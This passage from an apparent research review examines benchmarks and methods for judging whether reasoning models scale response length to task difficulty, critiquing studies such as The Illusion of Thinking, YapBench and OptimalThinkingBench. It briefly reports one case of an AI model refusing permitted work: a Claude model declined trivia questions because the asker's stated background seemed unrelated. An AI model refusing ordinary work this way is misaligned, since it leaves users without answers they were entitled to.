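Lee, Che and Peng found the same pattern in real data when they studied token complexity, the response length above which a model gets a question right. The Spearman correlation between response length and token complexity ranged from about 0 to 0.6, depending on the model, dataset and prompt. For GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro mathematics questions, it was 0.54 when the prompt told the model not to use proper grammar, and 0.08 when the prompt asked for only the final answer. The second correlation was bound to be low because nearly all the responses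 were about ten tokens long.

Lee and colleagues also tested a method that asks GPT-4o to guess how many tokens a question needs and then reason within that budget. The correlation was 0.51, no better than with the instruction about grammar. These moderate correlations may be slightly too high, because the researchers estimated each threshold from the same responses whose lengths they compared with it.

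The correlations show some adaptation, but they don't measure how much GPT-4o overwrote on easy questions. When told to think step by step, it averaged 266 tokens on GSM8K's school arithmetic and 635 on the harder MATH problems. The estimated minimum for the same accuracy was 24 tokens on GSM8K and 172 on MATH. Both the length and the minimum were higher on MATH, but GPT-4o wrote about 11 times the minimum on GSM8K and 3.7 times the minimum on MATH. It also wrote long chains for MMLU-Pro questions that it could answer correctly without reasoning, though these were shorter than its chains for questions it couldn't answer that way.

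A correlation can briefly summarize whether responses get longer as tasks get harder, but it doesn't measure fit, so a write-up should include the curve, or at least the typical response length at the easiest and hardest levels.

### The fall in effort on the hardest puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* contains the best-known curve of thinking tokens that rises and then falls with difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues counted the thinking tokens used by DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model distilled from it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and o3-mini at two effort settings. The models used more tokens as the puzzles grew, until near the size at which their accuracy reached zero. They then used fewer, even though most runs were well below the 64,000-token limit. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

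The paper interprets this as a fundamental limit on how reasoning models scale their effort. Critics objected to several parts of the design, and a revised version responds to their objections.

The number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles with each disk, so the solution to a large enough puzzle can't fit in the model's output. Shojaee and colleagues reply that accuracy collapsed at seven or eight disks, where the solution is short enough to fit. With eight disks, the first wrong move usually came around move 40 or 50 of 255. They also removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks.

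A rough calculation supports them on the smaller puzzles. At about 8 tokens per move, the eight-disk solution takes about 2,000 tokens. But the 12-disk solution takes about 33,000, and writing it once in the reasoning and again in the answer would exceed the limit. A model could sensibly stop early on a puzzle of that size, so the curve is more convincing up to about ten disks than for the largest puzzles.

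As a task gets longer, accumulated errors can make accuracy collapse even if the model's skill at each move stays the same. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of moves will complete 31 moves without error 73% of the time, 255 moves 8% of the time, and 1,023 moves almost never. To test this explanation, Shojaee and colleagues set DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero to remove the randomness. Accuracy still collapsed, and on the Tower of Hanoi it did so at eight disks instead of nine.

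This reply is incomplete, because a model can make mistakes without any randomness. Early first errors don't settle the matter either, because with a 1% error rate per move, the first mistake comes after about 100 moves on average, however long the solution is. A stronger reply is that models sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10, which we wouldn't expect if the error rate were constant. Accumulated errors could explain the fall in accuracy, but not the fall in reasoning tokens.

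The paper's first version included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution when the boat holds only three people. A short response to those puzzles could therefore be the right one. The revised version removes them and describes the problem as a shift in the puzzle's dynamics. Most models had already failed at three pairs, so the removal doesn't change the finding about accuracy.

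Critics also suggested that models should be free to write a program. Shojaee and colleagues answer that they wanted to study reasoning without outside help. That is a fair choice for their purpose, but it changes what counts as a fitting response. A short program solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, so a model with a code tool should produce a nearly flat curve.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested models with a solution method in the prompt, and accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as without it. They conclude that models struggle even to carry out prescribed steps. That conclusion is reasonable for the Tower of Hanoi, where the prompt gave the standard recursive method. But for Checker Jumping, another of the four puzzles, the prompt only described how to try moves and backtrack from dead ends, so the models still had to search for the solution.

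The objections weaken the claim of a fundamental limit more than they weaken the curve. Several models from early 2025 did use fewer tokens on harder puzzles that were still solvable. Another reason for caution is that the paper analysed only responses that followed the requested format. If some models declined to list every move and explained the method instead, this filter may have removed those responses.

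A newer model can show a similar drop. GPT-5.4 did so at low effort on the longest of Jiang and Zhai's reworded ordering puzzles, but not at high effort. A tester who finds a drop on the hardest tasks should therefore repeat the test at higher effort before calling it a limit of the model.

### Adapting to difficulty or repeating familiar patterns

Even a smoothly rising curve doesn't prove that a model adjusts its reasoning to the problem. It may have been trained on long solutions to hard problems and short solutions to easy ones, and learned to reproduce those lengths. The two explanations predict different curves only on unfamiliar problems.

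Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested this with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained the model, which had about 380 million parameters, from scratch to solve mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training examples contained traces of A*, a search algorithm that first explores the cells with the lowest sum of distance travelled so far and estimated distance left. Each trace recorded every cell that A* added to its list of cells to explore and every cell it examined, so the trace's length exactly measured how much work A* did.

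Wilson's algorithm generated all 500,000 training mazes. On 1,000 new mazes from the same algorithm, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and the length of its traces visibly rose with the length of the A* traces. On mazes with randomly placed walls, where loops were possible, this relationship disappeared. Palod and colleagues also tested the model on 100 grids with no obstacles between start and goal. It solved only 5, and on some of the easiest it kept producing tokens up to its limit of 32,000.

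The experiment shows that a model's trace lengths can track difficulty on familiar problems and stop tracking it on unfamiliar ones. But an empty grid, though trivial for a person, is not necessarily trivial for A*, so the empty grids may not have been easy by the paper's own measure. In the published example, the goal is only four moves from the start, and A* examines all eight cells in the rectangle between them. If the start and goal were in opposite corners of the open area, which is 22 cells wide, the same search could examine all 484 cells to find a 42-move path.

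The analysis by Palod and colleagues also has gaps. They give no correlation coefficients for their scatter plots, and they compare the points with a line on which the model's trace is exactly as long as the A* trace. A model whose traces were always twice as long would miss that line everywhere and still have a perfect correlation. The plots also don't separate correct runs from incorrect ones. Since 95 of the 100 attempts on empty grids failed, those lengths mainly show how long the model's traces are when it fails.

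#### What this implies for large reasoning models

Palod and colleagues argue that the result should make people cautious about treating long traces from systems like DeepSeek-R1 as a sign of effort. This caution is justified because a high correlation on standard benchmarks is weak evidence of adaptation if a model has seen thousands of similar problems, and few people outside the companies that build these models know what the training data contained.

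The experiment doesn't show that large models behave the same way. The small model had a vocabulary of 944 tokens and was trained to copy traces of a fixed algorithm on one kind of maze. Large reasoning models learn from a vast range of text, and many then go through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. That training could teach a model to continue until it has solved the problem, or it could favour long traces on every problem. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because the small model never had this training.

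Results from large models are mixed. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models fail at small River Crossing puzzles because few examples appear on the web. That would fit the idea that familiarity matters, but their evidence concerns accuracy, not response length. On Zhang and colleagues' newly generated problems, most reasoning models wrote more as the number of steps grew, but the templates may have been familiar to the models.

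A tester can adapt the maze experiment to a large model by giving it the same graded tasks in a familiar form and an unusual one. The swap puzzle could use cups and balls in one version and invented symbols and operations in the other. If response length rises with the number of swaps in both versions, the model is less likely to be copying lengths from training examples. If length rises only with cups and balls, the familiar form probably caused the rise.

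### Human response times and the length of the prompt

Human response times are another outside check, because they don't depend on how any model writes. De Varda and colleagues reported in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025) that the number of reasoning tokens tracks how long people take on the same problems. Dujmović has disputed this finding, as have Vankov and colleagues.

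A high correlation between the number of tokens a model uses and the time people take can result from pooling different tasks. Suppose people take about 5 seconds on arithmetic questions and 60 seconds on visual puzzles, while a model uses about 200 tokens on the first and 5,000 on the second. Pooling the two tasks gives a correlation close to 1, even if tokens and times are unrelated within each task. The model may only have learned to give long responses to visual puzzles. The tester should therefore calculate the correlation within each task as well as across all of them.

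Prompt length is another possible explanation. People need more time to read a longer problem, and a model may use more tokens to restate it. Response times and token counts would then rise together even if the reasoning were no harder. This confound affects graded benchmarks in general because harder problems often have longer statements, as Helzerman and colleagues found on HARP.

#### Partial correlation

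If the problems already exist, a tester can remove the effect of prompt length with a *partial correlation*. It measures how two quantities vary together after subtracting what a third one predicts about each:

partial r = (r_LD − r_LP × r_DP) / √[(1 − r_LP²)(1 − r_DP²)]

Suppose response length correlates with difficulty at 0.50 and with prompt length at 0.70, while difficulty correlates with prompt length at 0.60. The partial correlation between response length and difficulty, controlling for prompt length, is then (0.50 − 0.70 × 0.60) ÷ √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.60²)), or about 0.14. Prompt length accounts for most of the original correlation between response length and difficulty.

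This method suits tasks such as abductive reasoning, where the solver looks for the best explanation of a set of observations, because harder problems tend to include more observations and it is difficult to keep their length fixed. But if the extra observations are what makes a problem hard, controlling for prompt length removes part of the real difficulty, and the partial correlation will be too low. It can also be too high if a simple word count misses some of the effect of length, for example because dense technical prompts take more tokens to restate. It is therefore best to report the correlation both with and without the correction.

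#### Matching the prompts in advance

A cleaner approach is to write problems of similar length and decide which are harder before running any model. Moderation dilemmas, which ask whether a website should remove a post, are well suited to this because a small change in the facts can turn a clear case into a difficult one:

| Level | Case | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | A user posts a neighbour's home address so that other people can go there and threaten him. | 17 |
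| Hard | A user posts a landlord's home address so that former tenants can send him their legal claims. | 17 |

The rule against posting private addresses applies to both cases, but in the second it conflicts with a legitimate reason for sharing the address. If a model reasons longer about the second case, prompt length can't be the cause. The tester still needs many such pairs, because a single pair could differ in some other way, such as how often similar cases appear in the training data.

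Setting the difficulty in advance also avoids the circularity of measuring it by response length. But a dilemma may have no agreed answer, so accuracy can't confirm the difficulty labels. Instead, several people can judge each case independently before the test. If nearly all of them agree on the easy cases but split on the hard ones, that supports the labels without relying on the model.

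## Scoring excess and shortfall against a minimum

A model's responses can get steadily longer as tasks get harder and still be far longer than the tasks need. Several benchmarks measure this excess by comparing each response with a minimum, the least that would have been enough. The minimum comes from a different source in each benchmark, and a model can score well on any of them without matching its responses to the difficulty of the tasks.

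### Absolute and relative excess

This table shows invented token counts for one model on two questions.

| | Minimum | Mean response | Excess (mean − minimum) | Ratio (mean ÷ minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 400 | 360 | 10 |
| Hard | 5,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 1.2 |

The hard question accounts for 74% of the wasted tokens, but as a ratio to the minimum, its response is nearly the right size, while the easy question's response is ten times too long. Absolute excess is more useful for judging cost and waiting time, and the ratio is more useful for judging whether the model uses fewer tokens on easy tasks.

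Which questions cause most of the waste also depends on how often people ask them. If nine requests in ten are easy, easy questions contribute 324 wasted tokens to the average per request and hard ones contribute 100, so easy questions cause most of the waste even though each hard question wastes more. A report also needs to state how it averages ratios, because the mean of the two ratios here is 5.6, while the model's total output is only 1.27 times the total minimum.

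How the two scores change with difficulty depends on how a model pads its responses. A model that adds 360 tokens to every response has the same excess at both levels, but its ratio is 10 on the easy question and 1.07 on the hard one. A model that always writes 50% more than the minimum has a ratio of 1.5 at both levels, but its excess is 20 tokens on the easy question and 2,500 on the hard one. A write-up should therefore give the minimum and the mean at each level so that readers can calculate either score.

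Shortfall should be counted separately from excess. If a model stops after 500 tokens without solving the hard question, which takes at least 5,000, its excess is −4,500. In an average, that would cancel the excess on twelve easy questions. It is safer to calculate excess from correct runs only and report separately how many failed runs were shorter than the minimum.

### Characters beyond a minimal answer

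Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measure absolute excess in visible answers. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 prompts that call for a short reply. For each one, they wrote the shortest answer that is still correct and clear. The score for a response is

YapScore = max(0, response length − length of the minimal answer)

Both lengths are counted in characters, without formatting marks. For the freezing point of water in Celsius, the minimal answer is "0", so a two-sentence reply of 147 characters scores 146.

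The prompts fall into three categories: unclear input such as "help" or a row of dots, where the model should just ask what the user wants; questions about a single fact; and requests for one line of code. The *YapIndex* is the average of the three category medians. These are some of the 76 results, which cover models released up to December 2025:

| Model | Unclear input | Facts | One-line code | YapIndex |
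|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the model family behind ChatGPT's launch, has the lowest YapIndex. GPT-5 and Grok 4.1 Fast have almost the same index, but GPT-5 answers factual questions tersely and writes a lot when the input is unclear, while Grok does the reverse. The category medians are therefore more informative than the index. Borisov and colleagues suggest that models are becoming wordier over time, but the correlation between release date and YapIndex is only 0.21 across 57 models, which is compatible with no trend.

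The score leaves out correctness on the grounds that nearly any model can answer these prompts. A model that replied "OK." to everything would therefore have an index close to zero. So would a model that gave minimal answers to just over half the prompts in each category and essays to the rest, because the length of the longest responses doesn't affect the median. Every prompt calls for a short answer, so a model that is just as brief on hard problems would still do very well. Borisov and colleagues plan to add control tasks that call for detailed answers.

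The score also leaves out any reasoning trace that the provider reports separately. In one published example, the whole prompt is the digit "1". Olmo 3.1 32B Think generates several hundred words of reasoning, then replies "How can I help you? Ask me anything!" That reply is only a few characters longer than a typical minimal answer, so the model gets almost no penalty.

### Tokens beyond the shortest correct chain

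Pu and colleagues score the whole output, reasoning included. Their minimum for a question is the shortest correct chain found in repeated runs of several models. They calculate two scores, each averaged over all questions:

global overthinking = model's mean length − shortest correct chain from any model

local overthinking = model's longest chain − model's shortest chain

The global score measures excess, and the local score measures how much a model's response length varies on the same question. The five reasoning models, all from early 2025 or earlier, had global scores between 3,698 and 11,248 tokens. The eight ordinary models scored between 90 and 1,755 tokens.

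The paper also tests a way to lower these scores. A program estimates how many tokens a question needs, interrupts the model at intervals to tell it how many remain, and forces an answer at the deadline. The results show why excess should be reported with accuracy.

| Model | Global overthinking, before → after | Local overthinking, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 11,248 → 1,021 | 13,662 → 215 | 94% → 80% |
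| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5,755 → 1,148 | 4,232 → 725 | 92% → 80% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4,262 → 882 | 5,730 → 696 | 50% → 80% |

Under the deadline, QwQ-32B's excess fell by 91%, but its failure rate rose from 6% to 20% of the questions. Some of what the score had counted as excess was evidently useful. For the smallest model, the deadline reduced both excess and the failure rate.

A model can get a perfect local score by writing exactly 5,000 tokens on every question. The local score also tends to rise with the number of runs, because more runs give more chances of an extreme one. It is therefore comparable only between models with the same number of runs. The global score includes wrong answers in the mean and can fall below zero, so giving up early on hard questions lowers it and can hide padding on easy ones.

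### Tokens relative to another model

*DNR Bench* (Hashemi, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the ratio of the tokens a model generates to the tokens GPT-4o generates. Its 150 trick prompts need very little reasoning, and many have no answer. Without special instructions, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini used up to 70 times as many tokens as GPT-4o.

The length of GPT-4o's response is easy to collect, but it isn't a minimum. One prompt describes a child's concert stall, with some irrelevant arithmetic, and asks for the colour of the stage curtains. GPT-4o correctly replied in about 300 tokens that the question had no answer, while a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than 27,000, about 90 times as many. If the true minimum was 30 tokens, the distilled model's ratio to it is about 900 and GPT-4o's is about 10. A short reply seems sufficient for most of these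 prompts, because when Hashemi et al. gave a sample of them to colleagues, 80% of the replies had at most 20 words.

One category, "Indifferent", nearly tests the effect of ornate wording. Each prompt surrounds a trivial question with scholarly language. In one, the writer describes an astrophysicist friend who has to model how a rotating black hole bends light, and then asks how everything is going. GPT-4o gave a suitable reply within 1,000 tokens to 84% of these prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on to 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 to 4%.

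This is suggestive, but the scholarly anecdote contains a real physics problem, and a model may reasonably assume that the user wants it solved. A paired test would put the same small talk after equally long anecdotes, one with an easy problem and one with none. If a scholarly anecdote still led to the longest reasoning when it contained no problem, the language would be the likely cause.

Hashemi and colleagues added an instruction to point out when a question was unanswerable or when the user hadn't asked one. Responses became shorter, but GPT-4o's score on the "Indifferent" prompts fell from 84% to 8% because it no longer answered the question at the end.

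### Accuracy under a token allowance

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does not need a known minimum for each question. It uses easy questions on which the ideal amount of thinking is close to zero, and hard ones on which thinking clearly helps.

The easy set has 1,327 general questions and 133 simple problems from MATH. Llama 4 Maverick wrote the general questions, and the researchers kept only those it then answered correctly in all eight attempts. The hard set has 610 puzzles and competition problems. The researchers chose puzzle types that a small model with thinking solves more often than a much larger model without thinking.

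On the easy set, the score for an allowance of *t* tokens is the share of questions that a model answers correctly with fewer than *t* thinking tokens. The researchers average this over all allowances from 0 to 1,000. The result is simpler than it sounds. A correct answer with *k* thinking tokens earns

credit = max(0, 1 − k/1,000)

and a wrong answer earns nothing. With 400 thinking tokens, a correct answer is worth 0.6. The overall score combines the average credit on easy questions, E, with accuracy on hard ones, H:

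combined score = 2 × E × H ÷ (E + H)

This is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model can't make up for a very poor result on one set with a good one on the other. The table shows some of the results for 33 models from 2025 or earlier, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Easy questions (E) | Hard questions (H) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 78.6 | 65.0 | 71.1 |
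| gpt-oss-120b | 83.3 | 57.9 | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 71.3 | 58.3 | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, not thinking | 97.4 | 32.1 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 14.6 | 55.5 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, not thinking | 96.7 | 18.9 | 31.7 |

Qwen3-235B scores higher overall with thinking off, though it then solves only a third as many hard problems. That ranking depends on capping the token allowance at 1,000. With thinking on, the model averaged 1,632 thinking tokens on the easy questions, so most of its correct answers to them received little or no credit. With a cap of 5,000, its easy score would be roughly 66 and its combined score about 60, far above its score without thinking.

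On easy questions, only text that a model marks as thinking can lower its score. A model with thinking off could write a page about how many centimetres are in a metre without losing any points. This matters because models often move their reasoning into the visible answer when thinking is off. On hard questions, the number of tokens doesn't affect the score.

A model could also score well with only two settings, no thinking for easy questions and very long thinking for everything else. Aggarwal and colleagues in effect simulated this with a perfect router, which switched thinking off for the easy set and on for the hard set. The Qwen3 models' average score rose from 24.3 to 61.2, though the router made no distinctions within either set. To test whether thinking length is proportional to difficulty, the benchmark would need questions of intermediate difficulty and a record of length on all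 of them.

#### Answer options and other surface cues

One of the paper's side experiments comes closer to testing wording than the main score does. The researchers added irrelevant options to easy multiple-choice questions, for a total of 4 to 12 options per question. Averaged over five Qwen3 models, thinking length grew almost linearly, by 42 tokens per option. Going from 4 options to 12 added about 340 tokens, though the questions were not meaningfully harder.

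The straight line fits the averages very closely (R² = 0.94), but individual questions may vary much more. Some of the increase may also be justified, since a careful reader has to look at each option before dismissing it, though 42 tokens is a lot for an absurd option.

The models also produced longer reasoning for questions with numeric answers than for other easy questions, even when the answer was a simple fact. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that numbers trigger long reasoning because training emphasises mathematics. This is plausible, but the numeric questions were not rewordings of the others, so they may have differed in other ways.

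Short additions to the prompt also changed how much Qwen3 models thought on easy questions. Telling them not to overthink cut thinking by 23% with no loss of accuracy, and "Let's think step by step" increased thinking by 10%. These additions are instructions about effort, not changes of register, but they show that the prompt can change a model's excess on a question.

### Tokens after the first correct idea in a failed answer

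Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, look only at wrong answers. They divide each one into *thoughts*, or lines of attack, which often begin with a word like "alternatively". They then find the first thought that could have led to the right answer if the model had pursued it. Averaged over all failed answers, the score is

underthinking = 1 − (tokens up to the end of the first correct thought ÷ all tokens)

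In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview had a workable idea within 411 tokens, then went through 24 more thoughts and ended with a wrong guess after 7,681 tokens. The score is 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95. A failed answer that contains no correct thought scores 0, because the model apparently didn't understand the problem.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.65 on the hardest problems in a 500-problem sample of MATH, 0.59 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.37 on AIME 2024. The last figure is based on only about eight failures, because the model solved 73% of the 30 problems in AIME 2024.

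A measurement error affects all of these results. Two language models judge whether each thought could have worked, and a yes from either is enough to count it as correct. When Wang and colleagues checked the method on 55 wrong thoughts, it marked about 18% of them as correct. This error matters more in long answers. Suppose a failed answer consists of 25 equally long thoughts, all useless. If the judges' errors are independent, one of the first few thoughts will probably be marked correct, and the answer will score 0.78 on average instead of 0. The true effect is probably smaller, because judges tend to repeat their mistakes, but a tester should measure the error rate before trusting a high score.

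The score's name can also mislead, because the score measures too little persistence with one idea rather than too little text. Across the models tested, failed answers were more than three times as long as correct ones. A model that stops immediately without producing any good ideas gets 0, the best possible score.

### A judge's score for agents

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by editing files and running tests. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) had agents work on software issues from SWE-bench Verified, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score the full record of each run for overthinking, from 0 to 10. They define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning when the agent should get feedback from its environment. The score is based on three signs: long plans with little action, several actions at once without waiting for results,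 and quitting because of a prediction the agent never checked.

OpenAI's o1 had a higher average overthinking score at low reasoning effort (2.77) than at high effort (2.43). The paper describes the low-effort score as 35% higher, but these averages differ by only 14%. The difference is also small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 3 points in each group.

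The result seems paradoxical only if overthinking means using too many tokens. An agent that guesses at a fix and stops without running the tests may use so few tokens that a token count would show it did too little, but the judge would still count the unchecked guess as overthinking. The judge also couldn't have counted o1's reasoning, because OpenAI hides it, so the score reflects visible behaviour.

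Changing how the agent issued its actions had a much larger effect. When o1 at high effort could use built-in function calling instead of writing commands as text, its score fell from 2.43 to 1.05, and the share of issues it resolved rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. An agent can get a good score while doing a lot of wasted work. The paper's example of a 0 is a model that keeps trying similar configurations but waits for feedback after each attempt.

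### Applying the scores to paired prompts

All these benchmarks measure excess on a problem in a single wording. If a model writes 360 tokens too many, the wording may be the cause, or the model may do the same in any wording. Distinguishing the two requires a second version of the problem. We can extend the example from the start of this section with invented results for ornate wording.

| | Minimum | Plain | Ornate | Excess, plain | Excess, ornate | Wording ratio |
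|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 400 | 700 | 360 | 660 | 1.75 |
| Hard | 5,000 | 6,000 | 6,300 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1.05 |

If the plain and ornate versions of a prompt have the same minimum, it cancels out of any comparison between them, so the ornate wording adds 300 tokens at each difficulty level whatever the minimum is. Subtracting the minimum shows what share of the excess comes from the wording, which is 45% on the easy ornate prompt and 23% on the hard one. The rest of the excess also occurs with plain wording.

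Setting a separate minimum for each wording can hide the effect of the wording. Suppose every model in the comparison group pads its answers to the easy ornate prompt, and the shortest correct one has 340 tokens. The excess is then 700 − 340 = 360, the same as for the plain prompt, so the wording appears to have no effect. A tester should take a single minimum from the correct answers to both versions.

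The exception is the small amount of work needed to understand ornate terms. If that takes 30 tokens, the ornate wording raises the easy problem's minimum from 40 tokens to 70. The model then writes ten times the minimum in both wordings (400 ÷ 40 and 700 ÷ 70), so the relative score shows no effect, although the excess still rises from 360 tokens to 630. Absolute excess is more reliable for this comparison because a small correction to a tiny minimum can change the ratio greatly.

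Each score needs some adjustment before a tester can use it on pairs:

| Score | Adjustment |
|---|---|
| YapScore | Use one minimal answer for both versions, check correctness, and take the median of the differences within pairs |
| Global overthinking | Use one minimum per problem, taken from other models, and report accuracy in each wording |
| Local overthinking | Run both versions equally often, and use the result only to describe the noise between runs |
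| Accuracy under a token allowance | Count visible reasoning too, and plot a separate curve for each wording |
| Underthinking | Show the judge the plain version of the problem both times, and report the number of failures in each wording |
| Agent overthinking | Keep the task and tools the same, and hide the wording of the request from the judge |

The token allowance also has to exceed the longest response. With an allowance of 1,000, a model that thinks for 1,200 tokens about a plainly worded question and 2,400 about an ornate version gets no credit for either, so the score doesn't reflect the doubling in length. The underthinking score has a different problem, because the model may fail different questions in the two wordings. A tester can compare only the questions that the model failed in both wordings, though there will be few of these among easy questions.

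## What these measurements miss

Every score so far penalizes the extra text in a response to an ornate prompt, though some of that text may suit the person who asked. A response of a good length may still be bad. Many everyday tasks have no known minimum to compare a response with, and a model can learn to score well without judging difficulty.

### Ornate wording as a clue about the reader

Someone who writes "cardinality" probably knows what it means and may want a technical answer. A model that answers the ornate prompt differently may be using the wording as evidence about the reader, which the second condition of proportionality wrongly counts as a fault.

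Experts write differently from novices. In *RecQuest* (2025), people who knew a product area well wrote longer messages to a recommendation system than novices (17.3 words against 14.0) and named more specific product features. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,198 questions that intermediate and expert users asked an assistant for business software. The experts used nearly twice as many of the product's technical terms per question, but a standard readability formula rated their questions as easier to read, so technical vocabulary and complicated sentences don't always go together.

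There is also evidence that people prefer answers at their own level. In *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), 40 students asked a chatbot 1,270 questions and rated two answers to each, one standard and one adapted to the expertise the student had reported. The adapted answers averaged 4.36 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for the standard ones. About half the questions came from self-described novices and only 45 from self-described experts, so the result is better evidence for simplifying answers for novices than for giving experts technical ones.

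In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to rate the expertise of the user and the assistant in 25,033 Bing Copilot conversations from June 2024. On complex tasks, estimated satisfaction was lower when the user's expertise exceeded the assistant's (a correlation of −0.29), while on simple tasks there was almost no relationship (−0.04). The counting problem is a simple task, so this is a weak argument for answering it at length. A language model also estimated satisfaction from the conversations, and the correlations don't show that the gap in expertise caused the lower satisfaction.

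People also normally adapt to each other's language in conversation. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, had copies of GPT-4o with different writing styles talk to each other about what makes a good day. They took grammatical constructions from the second half of each conversation and checked whether the partner had used them in the first half. The odds that the partner had used a construction were about 22% higher than the odds for a speaker from an unrelated conversation. The same method gave about 26% for human telephone calls. GPT-4o adapted without being told to, so some change in style between plain and ornate prompts is to be expected.

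#### When the clue misleads

A user's wording is a poor guide to their expertise when they have copied it from elsewhere. Li and colleagues also had 13 users of the software take timed exams with the assistant's help. The novices often pasted in the exam questions, although the instructions told them not to. Their questions averaged 20.1 words and 1.97 technical terms, against 10.8 words and 1.22 terms for the experts, and a language model rated the novices as more expert. An assistant that relied on wording would have given the novices more technical answers than it gave the experts, although the novices were less able to follow them.

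Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, asked GPT-4o five times how expert the author of each exam question was. With a direct prompt, the model's self-agreement was only 0.41 on one set of questions and 0.31 on another, where 1 is perfect agreement. This test is a little unfair, since no real user is asking the exam questions and "unknown" may be the best reply. Cao and Huang propose that the assistant first ask the user a question or two.

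Park and colleagues got better results from wording, but under easier conditions. They gave GPT-4.1 ten earlier questions from the same student, with the student's own expertise ratings, before asking it to rate a new one. Its ratings from the text alone were off by an average of 0.49 levels on a five-level scale, compared with about 0.95 for always answering "novice". Wording therefore gives useful information about a person when the model has their earlier questions, which is rarely the case with a single prompt.

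#### Vocabulary and added content

Even when a word like "cardinality" correctly signals expertise, it mainly justifies a change of vocabulary. Li and colleagues designed their assistant on the assumption that novices want step-by-step explanations and experts want short, dense ones. If they are right, a model that takes "cardinality" as a sign of expertise should write less, because an expert doesn't need a page defining sets and subsets. Palta and colleagues suggest instead that experts want deeper and more detailed answers. That may be true of complex tasks, but there is little detail to add to a two-step counting problem.

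The tester should score the share of technical words separately from the number of steps, caveats and frameworks. The user's expertise doesn't justify a longer reasoning trace, since finding the answer takes the same work whoever asks.

Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, similarly distinguish between the phrasing of a factual answer, which may change with the asker, and the facts, which should not. They put a sentence about the asker before each question and tested six models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The Claude models used more complex language for askers with more authority, even on trivia questions. When the description was unrelated to the question, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on trivia fell from 87.6% to 60.0%, partly because it declined to answer. For example, it told a professional swimmer that a question about the hovercraft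 didn't seem related to the swimmer's background. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy barely changed on trivia but fell from 53.2% to 44.1% on biomedical questions.

#### Stating the expertise in both prompts

A direct test is to put the same sentence about the user into both prompts of a pair. One version of the pair begins "I'm new to counting problems", another begins "I teach combinatorics", and a third has no such sentence. If the wording matters only as a clue to expertise, it should stop mattering once the prompt states the expertise. These invented wording ratios show two possible results:

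| | Nothing stated | "I'm new to counting problems" | "I teach combinatorics" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | The model used wording to guess expertise |
| Model B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Wording lengthens responses whoever is asking |

Model A may still be at fault if it writes twice as much for the teacher as for the beginner, because it has then distinguished the two readers correctly but given the longer explanation to the wrong one. The results from *Who's Asking?* suggest keeping the sentence that describes the reader on the topic of the question, since an unrelated description can cause refusals. Some combinations of reader and question also sound odd, such as a beginner who asks about the "family of two-element subsets", although a student copying homework might write that.

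### Extra length that helps the reader

A one-word answer leaves out context, warnings and checks that a reader may want. If the response to the ornate prompt includes them, the extra text may not be padding.

However, the value of such content rarely depends on how the question is worded. A warning about mixing two medicines is as useful to someone who asks casually as to someone who asks formally. If only the formal asker gets it, the responses are still mismatched, but the problem is that the response to the casual asker is too short. A wording ratio can show that the two responses differ in length, but not which one is right.

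#### What happens when models write less

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) ran 31 open models on 1,485 problems and found that small models did better than large ones on 115 of them. Four large models, including Llama 3.1 405B, then answered these 115 problems again with a limit of 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension. Their median response fell from 197 tokens to 78, and their accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%. Three small models lost 3.1 percentage points of accuracy.

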